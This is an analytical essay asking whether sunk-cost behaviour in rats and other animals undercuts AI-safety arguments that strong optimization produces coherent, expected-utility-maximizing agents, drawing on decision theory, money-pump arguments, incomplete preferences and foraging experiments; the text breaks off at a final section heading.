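# Animal Sunk-Cost Behavior as Evidence on Whether Strong Selection Produces Coherent, Forward-Looking Agents

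## The claim that optimization removes sunk-cost behavior

A sunk cost is time, effort or money that an agent has already spent and cannot recover. Economists advise people to ignore it. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* gives the example of a car: an owner who would gain more by selling it than by keeping it should sell, whatever the purchase price was. People often do otherwise. The paper also cites the Concorde airliner, which continued to receive millions in funding after decision-makers had recognized it as a commercial failure. This case gave the bias its other name, the Concorde fallacy.

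Biologists and psychologists have reported similar persistence in animals, and their reports bear on a dispute about advanced AI. Several writers on AI safety argue that strong optimization removes wasteful inconsistency from an agent's choices and leaves an agent that chooses by expected future results. Natural selection is also an optimization process, and a very old one. If the argument holds for optimization in general, evolved animals should have lost any tendency to stick with a poor option because of what they have already put into it.

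### The basic test

A forward-looking agent compares its options only by their expected future results from its present situation. Past spending doesn't affect the comparison because, as *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* explains, the sunk cost is the same whichever option the agent chooses.

Suppose a rat has waited 20 seconds of a 30-second delay for a food pellet. A second rat has just arrived at an identical feeder with a 10-second delay. Both must wait 10 more seconds for the same pellet, and both could leave for another feeder. A forward-looking agent treats the two situations alike. If the first rat is more likely to stay, and nothing else differs between them, the time it has already waited has changed its choice. Sunk-cost sensitivity is a change in choice caused by past costs when the remaining costs, rewards and information are the same.

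Some invented numbers show why the 20 seconds already waited cancel out. Suppose the pellet is worth 12 units to the rat and each second of waiting reduces that by half a unit. With 10 seconds left, staying is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If the rat leaves, it is equally likely to reach a feeder with a net value of 10 units or one with a net value of 6, so leaving is worth 8 on average, and the rat should leave. Subtracting another 10 units from both options for the past 20 seconds gives −3 for staying and −2 for leaving, so leaving is still better by one unit.

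Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) describe a laboratory form of this comparison for mice, rats and humans in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*. A subject that has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second offer has 10 seconds left, as does one that has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second offer. For the rodents, the pitch of a tone signals the delay, so they don't have to guess how much remains. Each session has a time limit, so time spent waiting on one offer can't be spent on others.

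Wikenheiser and Redish (2012), in *Sunk costs account for rats’ decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*, write that because an animal cannot recover past resources, its "adaptive" choices should depend only on future benefits. Calling such choices "adaptive" applies an economic standard to biology. That step needs an argument, because a choice can be sensible in economic terms without being the one that natural selection favors.

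### Utility, coherence and dominated behavior

Utility is a number that stands for how much an outcome is worth to an agent. To maximize expected utility, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains, an agent assigns a value to each possible outcome and a probability to each outcome given each action, then takes the action with the highest average value:

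EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o that might follow action a. The rat's 8 units for leaving came from this formula: half of 10 plus half of 6.

An agent's choices are coherent when they are consistent with maximizing the expected value of one utility function over a stated set of outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences allow this, and *There are no coherence theorems* lists the four properties their theorem requires. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers (independence). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some mixtures of A and C to B, and prefers B to some other mixtures of A and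 C (continuity).

Nothing in those four properties settles what counts as an outcome. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) separates two possibilities. With state-based utility, the agent assigns value to conditions of the world at a time, whatever path led to them. The value of a state s then obeys what mathematicians call a Bellman equation:

V(s) = u(s) + max over actions a of E[V(s′) | s, a]

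Under state-based utility, a state is worth its own fixed value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. The past matters only as information about the present or the future. With trajectory utility, the agent values whole histories, so the path itself can matter. For example, a musician who wants to have played a song from beginning to end would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. The post's author later added a note doubting that the two definitions are useful, but stood by the broad argument. The definitions are useful for the rats at least. The two rats are in the same position under state-based utility, provided that their bodies and information also match. Under trajectory utility, a rat could simply value finishing the waits it has begun. Trajectory utility is so flexible that some utility function will fit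 any behavior.

Behavior is dominated when another available course of action would leave the agent better off by its own standards. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the subject, gives an example. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three apples fewer than if she had made no trades. As long as she likes apples at all, she is worse off, however much she values oranges.

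Fitness, by contrast, is an animal's expected reproductive success, which natural selection tends to increase. The animal need not want fitness or know about it. A rat may be seeking pellets while selection acts on the number of its descendants.

### Omohundro's argument from exploitation

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, brought this body of theory into the discussion of AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems converge on a design that follows von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that advanced AI systems will tend, among other things, to approximate rational economic behavior unless someone counteracts that tendency.

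The version of the claim that covers animals comes from a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Omohundro starts from the premise that an agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility or be open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Worse, other agents can profit from it, for instance by offering a set of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose on. Competitors therefore have an incentive to look for such flaws, which pushes economic agents toward rationality.

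Omohundro extends the point to evolution. He argues that competing species gain by finding and exploiting irrationalities in one another's behavior, and that natural selection then acts against the irrational behavior. In his slides for *Coopetition in biology economics and AI* (2009), random mutation supplies diversity, natural selection picks among the variants, and differential reproduction updates the population. He lists these mechanisms under the heading "Approximate Rational Behavior", and on the previous slide he warns that full rationality requires too many resources.

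A forager that wastes time because of sunk costs eats less, and if it leaves fewer offspring as a result, selection can act against the behavior even when no rival exploits it. A footnote in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* similarly observes that a penny lost through circular preferences can stand for time, which the agent loses and nobody else gains. An explanation based on exploitation would require a rival that benefits from a rat's persistence, perhaps by feeding at the better site while the rat waits at a worse one. Omohundro grants that evolution presses only on flaws that competitors are currently exploiting, though he exempts self-improving AI from this limit.

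*There are no coherence theorems* also disputes the underlying theory, objecting that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not address exploitation and that Omohundro's derivation left out completeness. On this view, an agent that cannot rank some pairs of options may still avoid every dominated strategy. The objection does not extend to cyclic preferences, since its author accepts in the discussion under the post that an agent with such preferences is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

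### Yudkowsky's argument from optimization

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader case, which doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent, in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI. He begins by showing how incoherent preferences can lead to losses. Imagine an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and that will pay $50 for a taxi to whichever city it prefers to its current one. If it starts in Berkeley, it takes three rides, spends $150, and ends up back in Berkeley, perhaps ready to set out again. Regardless of which city is nicest, the agent would have done better to stay put, as long as it prefers more money to less.

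A second example is closer to the waiting rat's situation. Offered a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain $1 million. Offered a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance of $5 million. No consistent utility function allows one person to hold both preferences, a result known as the Allais paradox. Yudkowsky uses a switch and two ten-sided dice to show how these preferences can lose money. The agent starts with the 10% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to throw the switch to the 9% chance of $5 million. When the first die comes up nine, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to throw the switch back. The agent reverses its ranking because it has progressed through a process whose terms it knew from the start.

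Yudkowsky then argues that optimization pressure, if it is strong and general enough, should eliminate behavior that a clearly visible alternative dominates. This can happen without anyone recognizing the behavior as incoherent, as long as particular cases produce clear losses. In his examples, a goal-seeking agent would prefer to drop the taxi rides, a reinforcement learner (a system trained by reward) would earn more reward without them, and "a fitness criterion would evaluate greater fitness" for their absence. The argument assumes that other things are equal and that the agent can eliminate the behavior with a reasonable amount of computation. Because he mentions fitness, evolved animals are a natural place to look for confirmation, although his conclusion concerns agents far more capable than a rat.

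Yudkowsky claims only that humans will be unable to predict any large coherence violation in such an agent. The agent could still fall short of perfect coherence, which would take more computation than any limited agent has. He reasons that the agent could remove any violation simple enough for a human to foresee, and that any violation large enough to be worth noticing would do enough damage to be worth removing. Sunk-cost sensitivity looks like a good candidate for removal, because an experimenter can predict it and the agent need only ignore the time it has already spent.

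Yudkowsky lists several ways the claim could fail. A process might build a capable agent but overlook one form of incoherence, though the agent would also have to leave it in place when correcting itself. Some incoherences may do so little harm that removing them isn't worth even a little computing power. The argument may not apply to some unusual mind designs. And an agent may be powerful without having undergone enough optimization. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* describes such a case, in which engineers run known algorithms with vast computing power and prevent the result from modifying itself. Neither article gives a measure of "strong" or "general". One reader, commenting on the companion article, guessed that general pressure means pressure along many dimensions at once. This vagueness makes the claim hard to apply to animals, since selection may be strong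 on one trait and negligible on another.

### The inference about animals

Neither writer applies the reasoning to sunk costs in these works. Spelled out for animals, it needs five premises:

1. State-based utility describes what the animal is after, so sunk-cost sensitivity is incoherent.
2. This incoherence leads the animal into dominated behavior.
3. Behavior that is dominated by the animal's own standards also lowers its fitness.
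4. A better rule is cheap to carry out, and mutation can supply it.
5. Selection has been strong and general enough to spread the better rule.

It follows that animals shaped by such selection should not show sunk-cost sensitivity. Every one of the five premises can fail.

The claim about state-based utility has some formal support. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* treats a policy as inconsistent if it leads to different final states from two starting points when both final states can be reached from either one. An agent that cares only about final states can act this way without error only if it is indifferent between them. Two rats with equal prospects fit the pattern if one stays and the other leaves. The argument does not apply if the animal also values the path, or if 20 seconds of waiting have changed internal conditions, such as its energy reserves, that affect what a pellet is worth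 to it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the related point that observers cannot infer coherence from behavior alone. Her example is two parked cars that look the same from the street, although the couple in one are enjoying each other's company and the couple in the other cannot agree where to go.

A sunk-cost error is hard to classify as dominated behavior because it causes no obvious loss like Alice's three apples or the taxi passenger's $150. A rat that sits out the old wait and abandons the fresh one ends with one pellet and one visit elsewhere, and whether it has lost anything depends on what each is worth to it. In the invented numbers above, persisting loses one unit. If leaving were worth 6 instead of 8, persisting would be right and abandoning the fresh wait would be the mistake. If leaving were worth exactly 7, neither choice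 would lose anything. Rules that take the past into account are also not always wasteful. *There are no coherence theorems* describes an agent that never accepts an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. Given some assumptions about foresight, such an agent avoids dominated strategies because it keeps track of its earlier choices.

Selection can also favor behavior that fails by the animal's own standards. AI Impacts notes that when an outside party shapes an agent, the pressure may be toward what that party prefers, with little added pressure toward coherence itself. Natural selection has no preferences, but it similarly favors whatever raises reproduction, so an incoherent habit that does so will spread. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a post its author labels low-confidence speculation, argues that mammals value play, friendship and the like for their own sake,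 although these evolved because they served fitness. It challenges believers in strong coherence, meaning a single fixed utility function over states, to explain why animals and humans lack it.

Ignoring elapsed time may be difficult for a nervous system that uses time spent as a stand-in for something harder to measure, such as the time remaining, even though the rule sounds simple. A mutation that removed the sunk-cost error might also remove something useful.

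The strength of selection is perhaps the hardest of the five to judge. According to AI Impacts, pressure for coherence changes an agent when the agent can detect the problem, the likely loss is large enough to deserve priority, the prospect of loss motivates a change, and the agent can alter its own preferences. An evolving population meets these conditions, if at all, in a different form. The loss has to affect reproduction, and heritable variants without the flaw have to exist. If the rat makes one such error in every 50 foraging choices, losing one unit each time, and each choice is worth about 8 units, it loses about 0.25% of its intake. Grace, who counts selection among the ways coherence pressure might act, observes that the pressure has evidently not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that the comparison with AI is not straightforward.

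### Possible readings of the evidence

A laboratory report of sunk-cost sensitivity in rats may be mistaken. The rats still waiting after 20 seconds may be the ones that wanted the pellet most from the start, in which case the time already spent did not cause them to keep waiting. This is attrition bias, a false trend that appears because the cases still present late in a process differ from those that dropped out. The result would then come from a flawed comparison and would not count against the inference that optimization removes sunk-cost behavior.

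The effect could also be real and the animal coherent. If waiting or working makes a rat hungrier, the pellet becomes worth more to it, and a forward-looking rat has good reason to stay. Experimenters can check this by changing the animal's energy reserves independently of how long it has waited or worked. If internal state explains the whole difference, the behavior fits state-based utility, as long as the state includes the animal's physical condition.

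A third possibility is that the behavior is incoherent but does little harm, or comes from a rule that benefits the animal on average across the conditions in which its species evolved. Yudkowsky's exceptions allow for the first case, since he does not expect optimization to remove behavior that does no damage. The second case is a bigger problem for the inference, because selection for fitness could then favor a rule that looks incoherent in a particular test, and an observer who expected consistent, forward-looking choice in every test would be wrong about the animal.

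Finally, the behavior may be an incoherence that reduces fitness but that selection has not removed. On this reading, animals following a better rule would have left more offspring, but no such rule spread because the right mutations never arose, selection was too weak, or conditions changed faster than the population did. Only this reading would make the animals direct evidence against the claim that strong optimization removes dominated behavior. Even then, a defender of the claim could reply that natural selection was never strong or general enough to count as a test.

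## When a rational agent's past may affect its choices

A forward-looking agent would make the same choice in either waiting rat's position, because each rat has 10 seconds left. That conclusion depends on what the rats know, what they value, and whether they can rank their options at all. In one standard mathematical model, the past has no effect on a rational agent's choices. Relaxing the model's assumptions can give the agent good reasons to consider the past, but some ways of relaxing them would make any behavior count as rational.

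### Why the current state can be enough

The model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The chance of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. The best total reward that the agent can expect from a state then obeys the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

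Here s is the current state and a is an action available in it. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking that action in that state. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching each one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later. V(s), the value of the state, is the highest expected total of discounted future rewards. The simpler equation earlier is the case where γ is 1 and the reward depends only on the state.

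The past doesn't affect which choice is best here, for the same reason that the 20 seconds already waited canceled out earlier. Reward already collected adds the same amount to every plan still open, and the chances of future rewards depend only on the current state and on what the agent does next. An optimal policy can therefore be a list of one action for each state, with no record of how the agent got there. The agent could still use its past to break an exact tie, since either action would do equally well.

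The rat's invented numbers fit this form. The pellet is worth 12 units, each second of waiting costs half a unit, and leaving is worth 8. If the state is d, the number of seconds left, then V(0) = 12 and, for every longer wait,

V(d) = the larger of 8 and V(d − 1) − 0.5

With 7 seconds left, staying is worth 8.5, so the rat should stay. With 8 seconds left the options tie, and with 9 or more it should leave. A rat 25 seconds into a 30-second wait should stay, while a rat at the start of the same wait should leave. Persistence grows here because less waiting remains, not because of sunk costs, so the basic test compares animals with equal time remaining.

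The state must also include everything that affects the future. If a session ends after an hour, the state must include the time left, because leaving a feeder is worth less when there is no time to use another one. The reward at each step must depend only on the current state and action. A bonus for finishing a task the agent started meets this requirement only if the state records that the agent started it.

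### When the past is evidence

An animal often can't observe the whole state. Suppose the feeder gives no signal, and the delay is equally likely to be any whole number of seconds from 1 to 20. A rat that has just arrived should expect to wait 10.5 seconds. If 10 seconds pass without food, the remaining wait is equally likely to be any whole number of seconds from 1 to 10, which averages 5.5. After t seconds without food, the expected remaining wait is (21 − t)/2 seconds.

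With the same invented values, waiting is worth 12 − 5.25 = 6.75 to a rat that has just arrived, so it should leave for the 8 units available elsewhere. After 10 seconds, waiting is worth 12 − 2.75 = 9.25, so if a closed door had held a rat at the feeder for those 10 seconds and then opened, the rat should stay. The elapsed time changes the rat's choice only because it is evidence about how much longer the wait will be. An observer who didn't know how the delays were distributed could easily mistake this for a sunk-cost error.

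Other distributions have different effects. If a pellet arrives with a probability of one in ten each second, regardless of the past, the expected remaining wait is always 10 seconds, so the time already waited is no evidence of how much longer the rat must wait. If half of all feeders are also empty, 10 seconds without a pellet cut the chance that this one works from 50% to about 26%, and the rat has more reason to leave than when it arrived. A claim that persistence is forward-looking therefore needs evidence about the actual distribution of delays and about whether the animal had a chance to learn it. The tones that Redish and colleagues used to signal the remaining delay are meant to rule out this forward-looking explanation, provided that the rodents have learned what the tones mean.

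When some facts are hidden from an agent, mathematicians replace the state with the agent's probabilities for each possible state, known as a belief state. A Bellman equation then applies to beliefs, and memory affects the agent's choices only through them. But John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, warns in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that his proof fails when the agent is uncertain about the current state. One complication is that the agent may then arrange the world to store information for later.

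Someone who is free to invent a rat's expectations about delays can make almost any pattern of staying and leaving look rational.

### Utility over states and over trajectories

The same problem is worse when someone is free to invent the agent's values. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, works through it in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. He first points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent's preferences at one moment, among gambles it may never face. Yudkowsky's argument that optimization removes incoherence concerns what an agent does over time, so it needs its own definition of coherence.

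Ngo describes two views of outcomes, which correspond to state-based and trajectory utility. In the first, outcomes are world-states, or snapshots of the universe at an instant, and the agent's choices must fit the Bellman equations for some utility function over those states. In the second, outcomes are world-trajectories, or complete histories of the universe. Yudkowsky's taxi passenger, who travels in a circle between cities, is incoherent if only the present city matters and staying put was possible. If trajectories matter, the passenger may be coherent, because they may value going in circles.

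No coherence theorem requires utility to be defined over states, and some sensible goals don't fit that form. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a particular book every year for a thousand years. Records of whether someone read it one year may not survive to the next, so there may be no single moment when the state of the world shows whether the author succeeded.

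But trajectory utility rules out no behavior, as Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had pointed out in criticizing Yudkowsky's argument. For any agent, we can score each possible history by the number of choices in it that match what the agent actually does, and the agent will maximize that score. This works for a rat that honors sunk costs, one that ignores them, and one that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but argues that he missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior.

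Wentworth replies that coherence has content only once someone specifies what the utility is over. His theorem about agents that care only about final states works because they get no reward along the way. For example, an agent that can reach every state but always stays where it is must value all final states equally. If the modeler may add rewards at earlier steps, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards. *Coherence of caches and agents* makes a similar restriction, showing that the value function is no longer arbitrary once only long-term utility counts. For a rat, we could specify that only its energy reserves at the end of the day matter. A rat that ended the day with less because it kept waiting on account of time already spent would then be making a mistake.

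AI Impacts argues instead that strange utility functions are possible, but that processes that increase coherence would rarely produce them. A creature that is unsure whether a red ball is worth 10 blue balls or 15 will probably become consistent by settling on a value such as 12. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue purchases. The made-up score is therefore a poor guess about an animal, but selection might well produce a simpler taste for finishing things.

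Going back to states doesn't solve the problem if memories count as part of the state, and there are good reasons to count them. Ngo notes that a trip from a good place to a bad one and back may look pointless, even though the traveler has learned something. But if memories count, nobody returns to the same state. Someone who comes back to San Francisco after a round trip is older and remembers the trip.

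Sunk-cost behavior in rats can count as rational if the state and rewards are allowed to depend on the past. Suppose the state records both the seconds left and the length of the wait the rat remembers, and a pellet is worth 2 units more after a 30-second wait than after a 10-second one. With 10 seconds left, staying is worth 12 + 2 − 5 = 9 to a rat on the 30-second wait and 12 − 5 = 7 to a rat just starting the 10-second wait. Leaving is worth 8, so the first rat stays and the second leaves. Both choices satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, but the only basis for adding the 2 units is the behavior they are meant to explain.

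People normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, most observers would call that inconsistent, even though the second offer comes with a memory of the first. Ngo concludes that the claim about optimized agents has content only when humans decide which features of an outcome matter, and that the standard coherence arguments then no longer apply. He prefers to speak of goal-directedness, which he regards as openly subjective. He later came to doubt the two definitions, but the problem remains, because a modeler can add the rats' 2 units under any definition that lets memory change value freely.

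### What money-pump arguments assume about the past

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Arguments that use money pumps to show that sunk-cost sensitivity leads to sure losses start from an assumption about the past, so we still need to settle what counts as an outcome.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson explicitly states a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Options the agent has passed up and routes it might have taken make no difference.

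One of his pumps shows where the assumption does its work. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and knows in advance that it will face up to three offers:

1. It can pay a penny and keep A, which ends the game.
2. If it declines, it can swap A for B, which also ends the game.
3. If it declines again, it can swap A for C.

The agent reasons backward. At the last offer it would take C, because it prefers C to A. Declining the second offer would therefore lead to C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Declining the first offer would therefore lead to B, and it would rather pay a penny and keep A than have B. So it pays the penny, though it could have kept A for free.

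Suppose the agent had resolved at the outset to decline every offer and would keep to that plan at the last one. Foreseeing this, it would turn down all three offers and leave with A and its penny. Philosophers call this policy resolute choice. Separability rules it out, because the agent would be refusing C on account of a plan it made earlier. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice, but doing so requires a further argument about rationality.

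Separability holds in a Markov decision process because rewards add up, but in a money-pump argument it is a premise, and one that comes very close to assuming that sunk costs are irrelevant. Doody, in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, describes an opera-goer who paid $100 for a ticket and now feels that staying home would be nicer. Someone who had found the same ticket would readily stay home. The opera-goer honors the sunk cost by going anyway if, with all else fixed, they would have stayed home had they not spent the money. Doody observes that this appears to violate separability, so a money-pump argument that assumes separability can't serve as independent proof that the opera-goer is irrational.

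"All else fixed" is also hard to define. Doody asks whether it includes guilt about wasting a ticket, or the memory of buying it. The question is just as hard to answer in rat experiments, because an experimenter ordinarily can't make a rat wait 20 seconds without also giving it a memory of the wait.

An agent might escape a money pump by relabeling outcomes, treating "A when I could have kept A for free" as a different outcome from plain A with a penny missing. If every such distinction were allowed, no sequence of choices could be irrational. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if, and only if, rationality requires indifference between them. Under this test, some differences in the alternatives still matter. Someone may reasonably dislike staying home when the alternative was mountaineering, because that would be cowardly, but not mind it when the alternative was visiting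 Rome.

This keeps the theory from being empty, but it depends on a judgment about what an agent may reasonably care about. Applying it to the rats would require deciding whether an agent may reasonably care that a pellet ends a long wait, which is the point in dispute.

A sound money-pump argument would show that certain preferences are irrational, but not that natural selection would eliminate them. Gustafsson holds that an agent's preferences are irrational if they would force it into an irrational choice in some possible situation, however unlikely. He doesn't claim that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. Natural selection can act only on losses that animals actually suffer.

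### Incomplete preferences and refused options

The past can also matter if the agent does not rank some of its options against each other. The philosopher Elliott Thornley develops this case in *There are no coherence theorems*. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still prefer neither after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

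Such gaps appear to leave an agent open to trades that make it worse off. Suppose an agent holds A and has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up with something worse than it started with. Its preferences allow both swaps but don't require them.

Thornley's rule removes the danger by requiring that an agent never accept anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A, it will not take A−, so it keeps B. A second agent that holds B but never had A may take A−. The two agents face the same choice but may act differently because of their histories. This violates separability, but neither agent pursues a dominated strategy or loses anything by its own standards.

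The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backward from them. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, and it prefers B to C. The rule would make it act against that preference only by excluding B, which requires B to be worse than A. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too. But an agent with foresight would not have turned down A for a choice between two worse options.

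The rule can make the waiting rats show what looks exactly like a sunk-cost effect. Suppose a rat cannot rank a pellet after 30 seconds against an immediate visit to another feeder, and it starts to wait. After 20 seconds it can still leave, but the visit would now come 20 seconds later, which is strictly worse than the visit it turned down, so under the rule it stays. A rat that has just arrived and faces a 10-second wait has turned down nothing, so it may stay or leave. The earlier demonstration that past costs cancel out depends on the rat being able to rank its options. When it can't, subtracting the same cost from both options leaves them unranked, and under the rule the rat's choice can depend on what it turned down before.

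An experiment could test the limits of this explanation. If the other feeder improves enough to make up for the lost 20 seconds, the old rat becomes free to leave. A longer past wait would require a larger improvement. The guarantee also fails when there are surprises. If the remaining delay suddenly jumps to a minute, both staying and leaving may be worse than the visit the rat first gave up, in which case the rule excludes both and gives no guidance.

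In the discussion under Thornley's post, Shah objects that coherence theorems do exist and proves a small one: if an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and no series of switches can drain its money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts the proof but replies that it rules out only cycles. The proof also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. They end up agreeing on the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Another commenter finds completeness reasonable and asks for a concrete example of a highly capable, economically useful system that lacks it. That request is fair, and an abstract proof that incomplete preferences can be safe doesn't meet it.

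A simpler rule, to accept a trade only for something strictly better, needs no memory but can miss improvements that take more than one trade. Wentworth proposed the rule, and Thornley gave a counterexample in a comment in the discussion of *Why not subagents*. Suppose the agent can swap A for B, and then B for A+, an improved A. An agent that plans ahead makes both swaps, but one following this rule refuses the first because B isn't strictly better than A, so it never gets A+.

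*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows formally that, under one history-based rule, some sets of options stay unranked however many choices the agent faces. If no new options appear along the way, none of the gaps in its preferences close. An agent following this rule therefore does not gradually fill in its preferences until it becomes an ordinary utility maximizer.

The rule's assumptions are a more serious difficulty for animals, because the rule requires an agent to remember what it refused and to foresee its later choices. Thornley says that when an agent lacks this foresight, its dominated choices need not show a defect in its preferences. So the rat's preferences may not be defective, but it still loses food.

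### Persistence when neither option is better

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), in *Choices Without Preferences*, divide the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which covers how an agent ranks its options, and implementation theory, which covers what it does when the ranking doesn't determine a choice. They argue that two kinds of policy work well in such cases. Under a conservative policy, the agent keeps its current arrangement unless something is definitely better. Under a coherently arbitrary policy, it makes an initial choice at will and then treats that choice as a precedent. They argue that this approach helps explain apparent anomalies such as the sunk-cost effect. According to IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), the benefits of sticking with a choice are consistency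 and stability.

The argument starts from doubts that people's preferences are complete. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that a complete ranking would give everyone an infinitely precise price for every object. But a person may value a mug at somewhere between $5 and $10, with no exact amount they consider equal to it. Preferences can also be incomplete because values conflict, as in Sartre's example of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. When someone has no complete ranking of the options, an arbitrary choice between them need not be a mistake.

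The supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* reports an experiment in which 470 undergraduates gave their price limits for a university mug. On average, those who imagined owning the mug would sell it for anything above $11.23, while those who imagined buying it would pay up to $7.02. Other students imagined choosing between the mug and money without owning either. Asked when they would take the money, they said above $9.50, but asked when they would take the mug, they said below $7.36. This gap is hard to explain by a dislike of losses, because these students had no mug to lose. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the experiment concerned ownership, not past investment.

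The supplement also contains a simulation comparing how well different policies do. Each trader held two goods, each with two qualities. A trader definitely preferred one good to another only if it was better on both qualities, so many pairs of goods were unranked. Over 50 rounds, the traders received random offers to exchange one of their goods. When the goods were unranked, some traders chose at random, some always kept what they had, and some followed precedents set by their own earlier choices. Each comparison used a million runs in which the traders received identical offers. The measure was how often one trader ended up with a definitely better pair than the other.

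With perfect memory, the traders who followed precedents often beat the random traders and never lost to them. They also never lost to the traders who kept what they had, but beat them in only 0.34% of runs. When each precedent had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, the traders who kept what they had began to win some of the comparisons, and at 10% their advantage was much larger. An animal with an imperfect memory might therefore do better by keeping what it has.

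But staying put differs from sunk-cost sensitivity. A conservative rat keeps waiting because it is already waiting, whether it has waited for 2 seconds or 20. This policy explains why animals persist, but it would need an addition, such as memory of the options they refused, to explain why they persist more after investing more.

A rival explanation of persistence doesn't require preferential gaps. In the discussion of *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability*, one participant suggests that people who are indifferent stick with the default because a trade may lead to regret and feeling foolish. The reply is that these benefits of not trading should also outweigh small preferences, so exact indifference has no special role. A small drawback to switching could therefore explain much persistence, but it would be the same for both rats and so couldn't explain a difference between them.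 It will be hard to tell the explanations apart in animals, because an animal that doesn't respond to a small improvement in one option may have a preferential gap or may simply not have noticed the improvement.

Neither Thornley's rule nor the conservative policy justifies persisting when leaving is clearly better. IESE Business School itself counts the Concorde among the projects that needed a change of direction.

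### When an appeal to internal state has content

Changes inside an agent can alter how much it values an outcome. Ngo mentions someone who has just won a million dollars and now cares less about other cash prizes. Waiting might likewise make a rat hungrier. Suppose a researcher proposes that 20 seconds of waiting raises the pellet's value from 12 units to 14. Staying is then worth 14 − 5 = 9, and the rat that has waited is right to stay. So far this explanation is no better than adding 2 units for a remembered wait, because the arithmetic is the same and the only evidence for either is the choice it explains.

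Hunger has the advantage that a researcher can measure it separately, for instance from the animal's weight, its blood sugar, or how much it eats when food is freely available. The measurement could contradict the proposal, because twenty seconds of sitting still uses very little energy and the two rats may be equally hungry.

A researcher can also change an animal's state directly, as experimenters have done with starlings and locusts. If hunger explains the difference, a little food should make the rat that has waited a long time leave, and withholding food should make the new arrival stay even though it has not waited long. These tests separate hunger from elapsed time, which normally increase together.

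The explanation must also use few variables. A model with one number for hunger, which has one fixed effect on the pellet's value, can easily fail to fit the data. If the researcher can add thirst, fatigue, boredom and a separate memory of every earlier wait, and adjust the effect of each, some combination will fit any results.

Finally, the account should predict choices that weren't used to build it. If the pellet is worth 14 units to a hungry rat, staying is better than leaving whenever fewer than 12 seconds remain. For a less hungry rat, the threshold is 8 seconds. The researcher can set the pellet's value using tests at 10 seconds, then check whether hungry rats stay with 11 seconds left and leave with 13.

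The same standards apply to memory. If the rat remembers past delays and uses them to estimate the present one, changing the distribution of delays should change its persistence. If it values finishing a wait for its own sake, that taste should show up in other tasks, and the rat should give up a measurable amount of food to satisfy it. Without such tests, any difference that remains after the researcher matches the rats' hunger and information is unexplained, and calling it a "preference for finishing" only renames it.

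## Field observations and laboratory tests of persistence after investment

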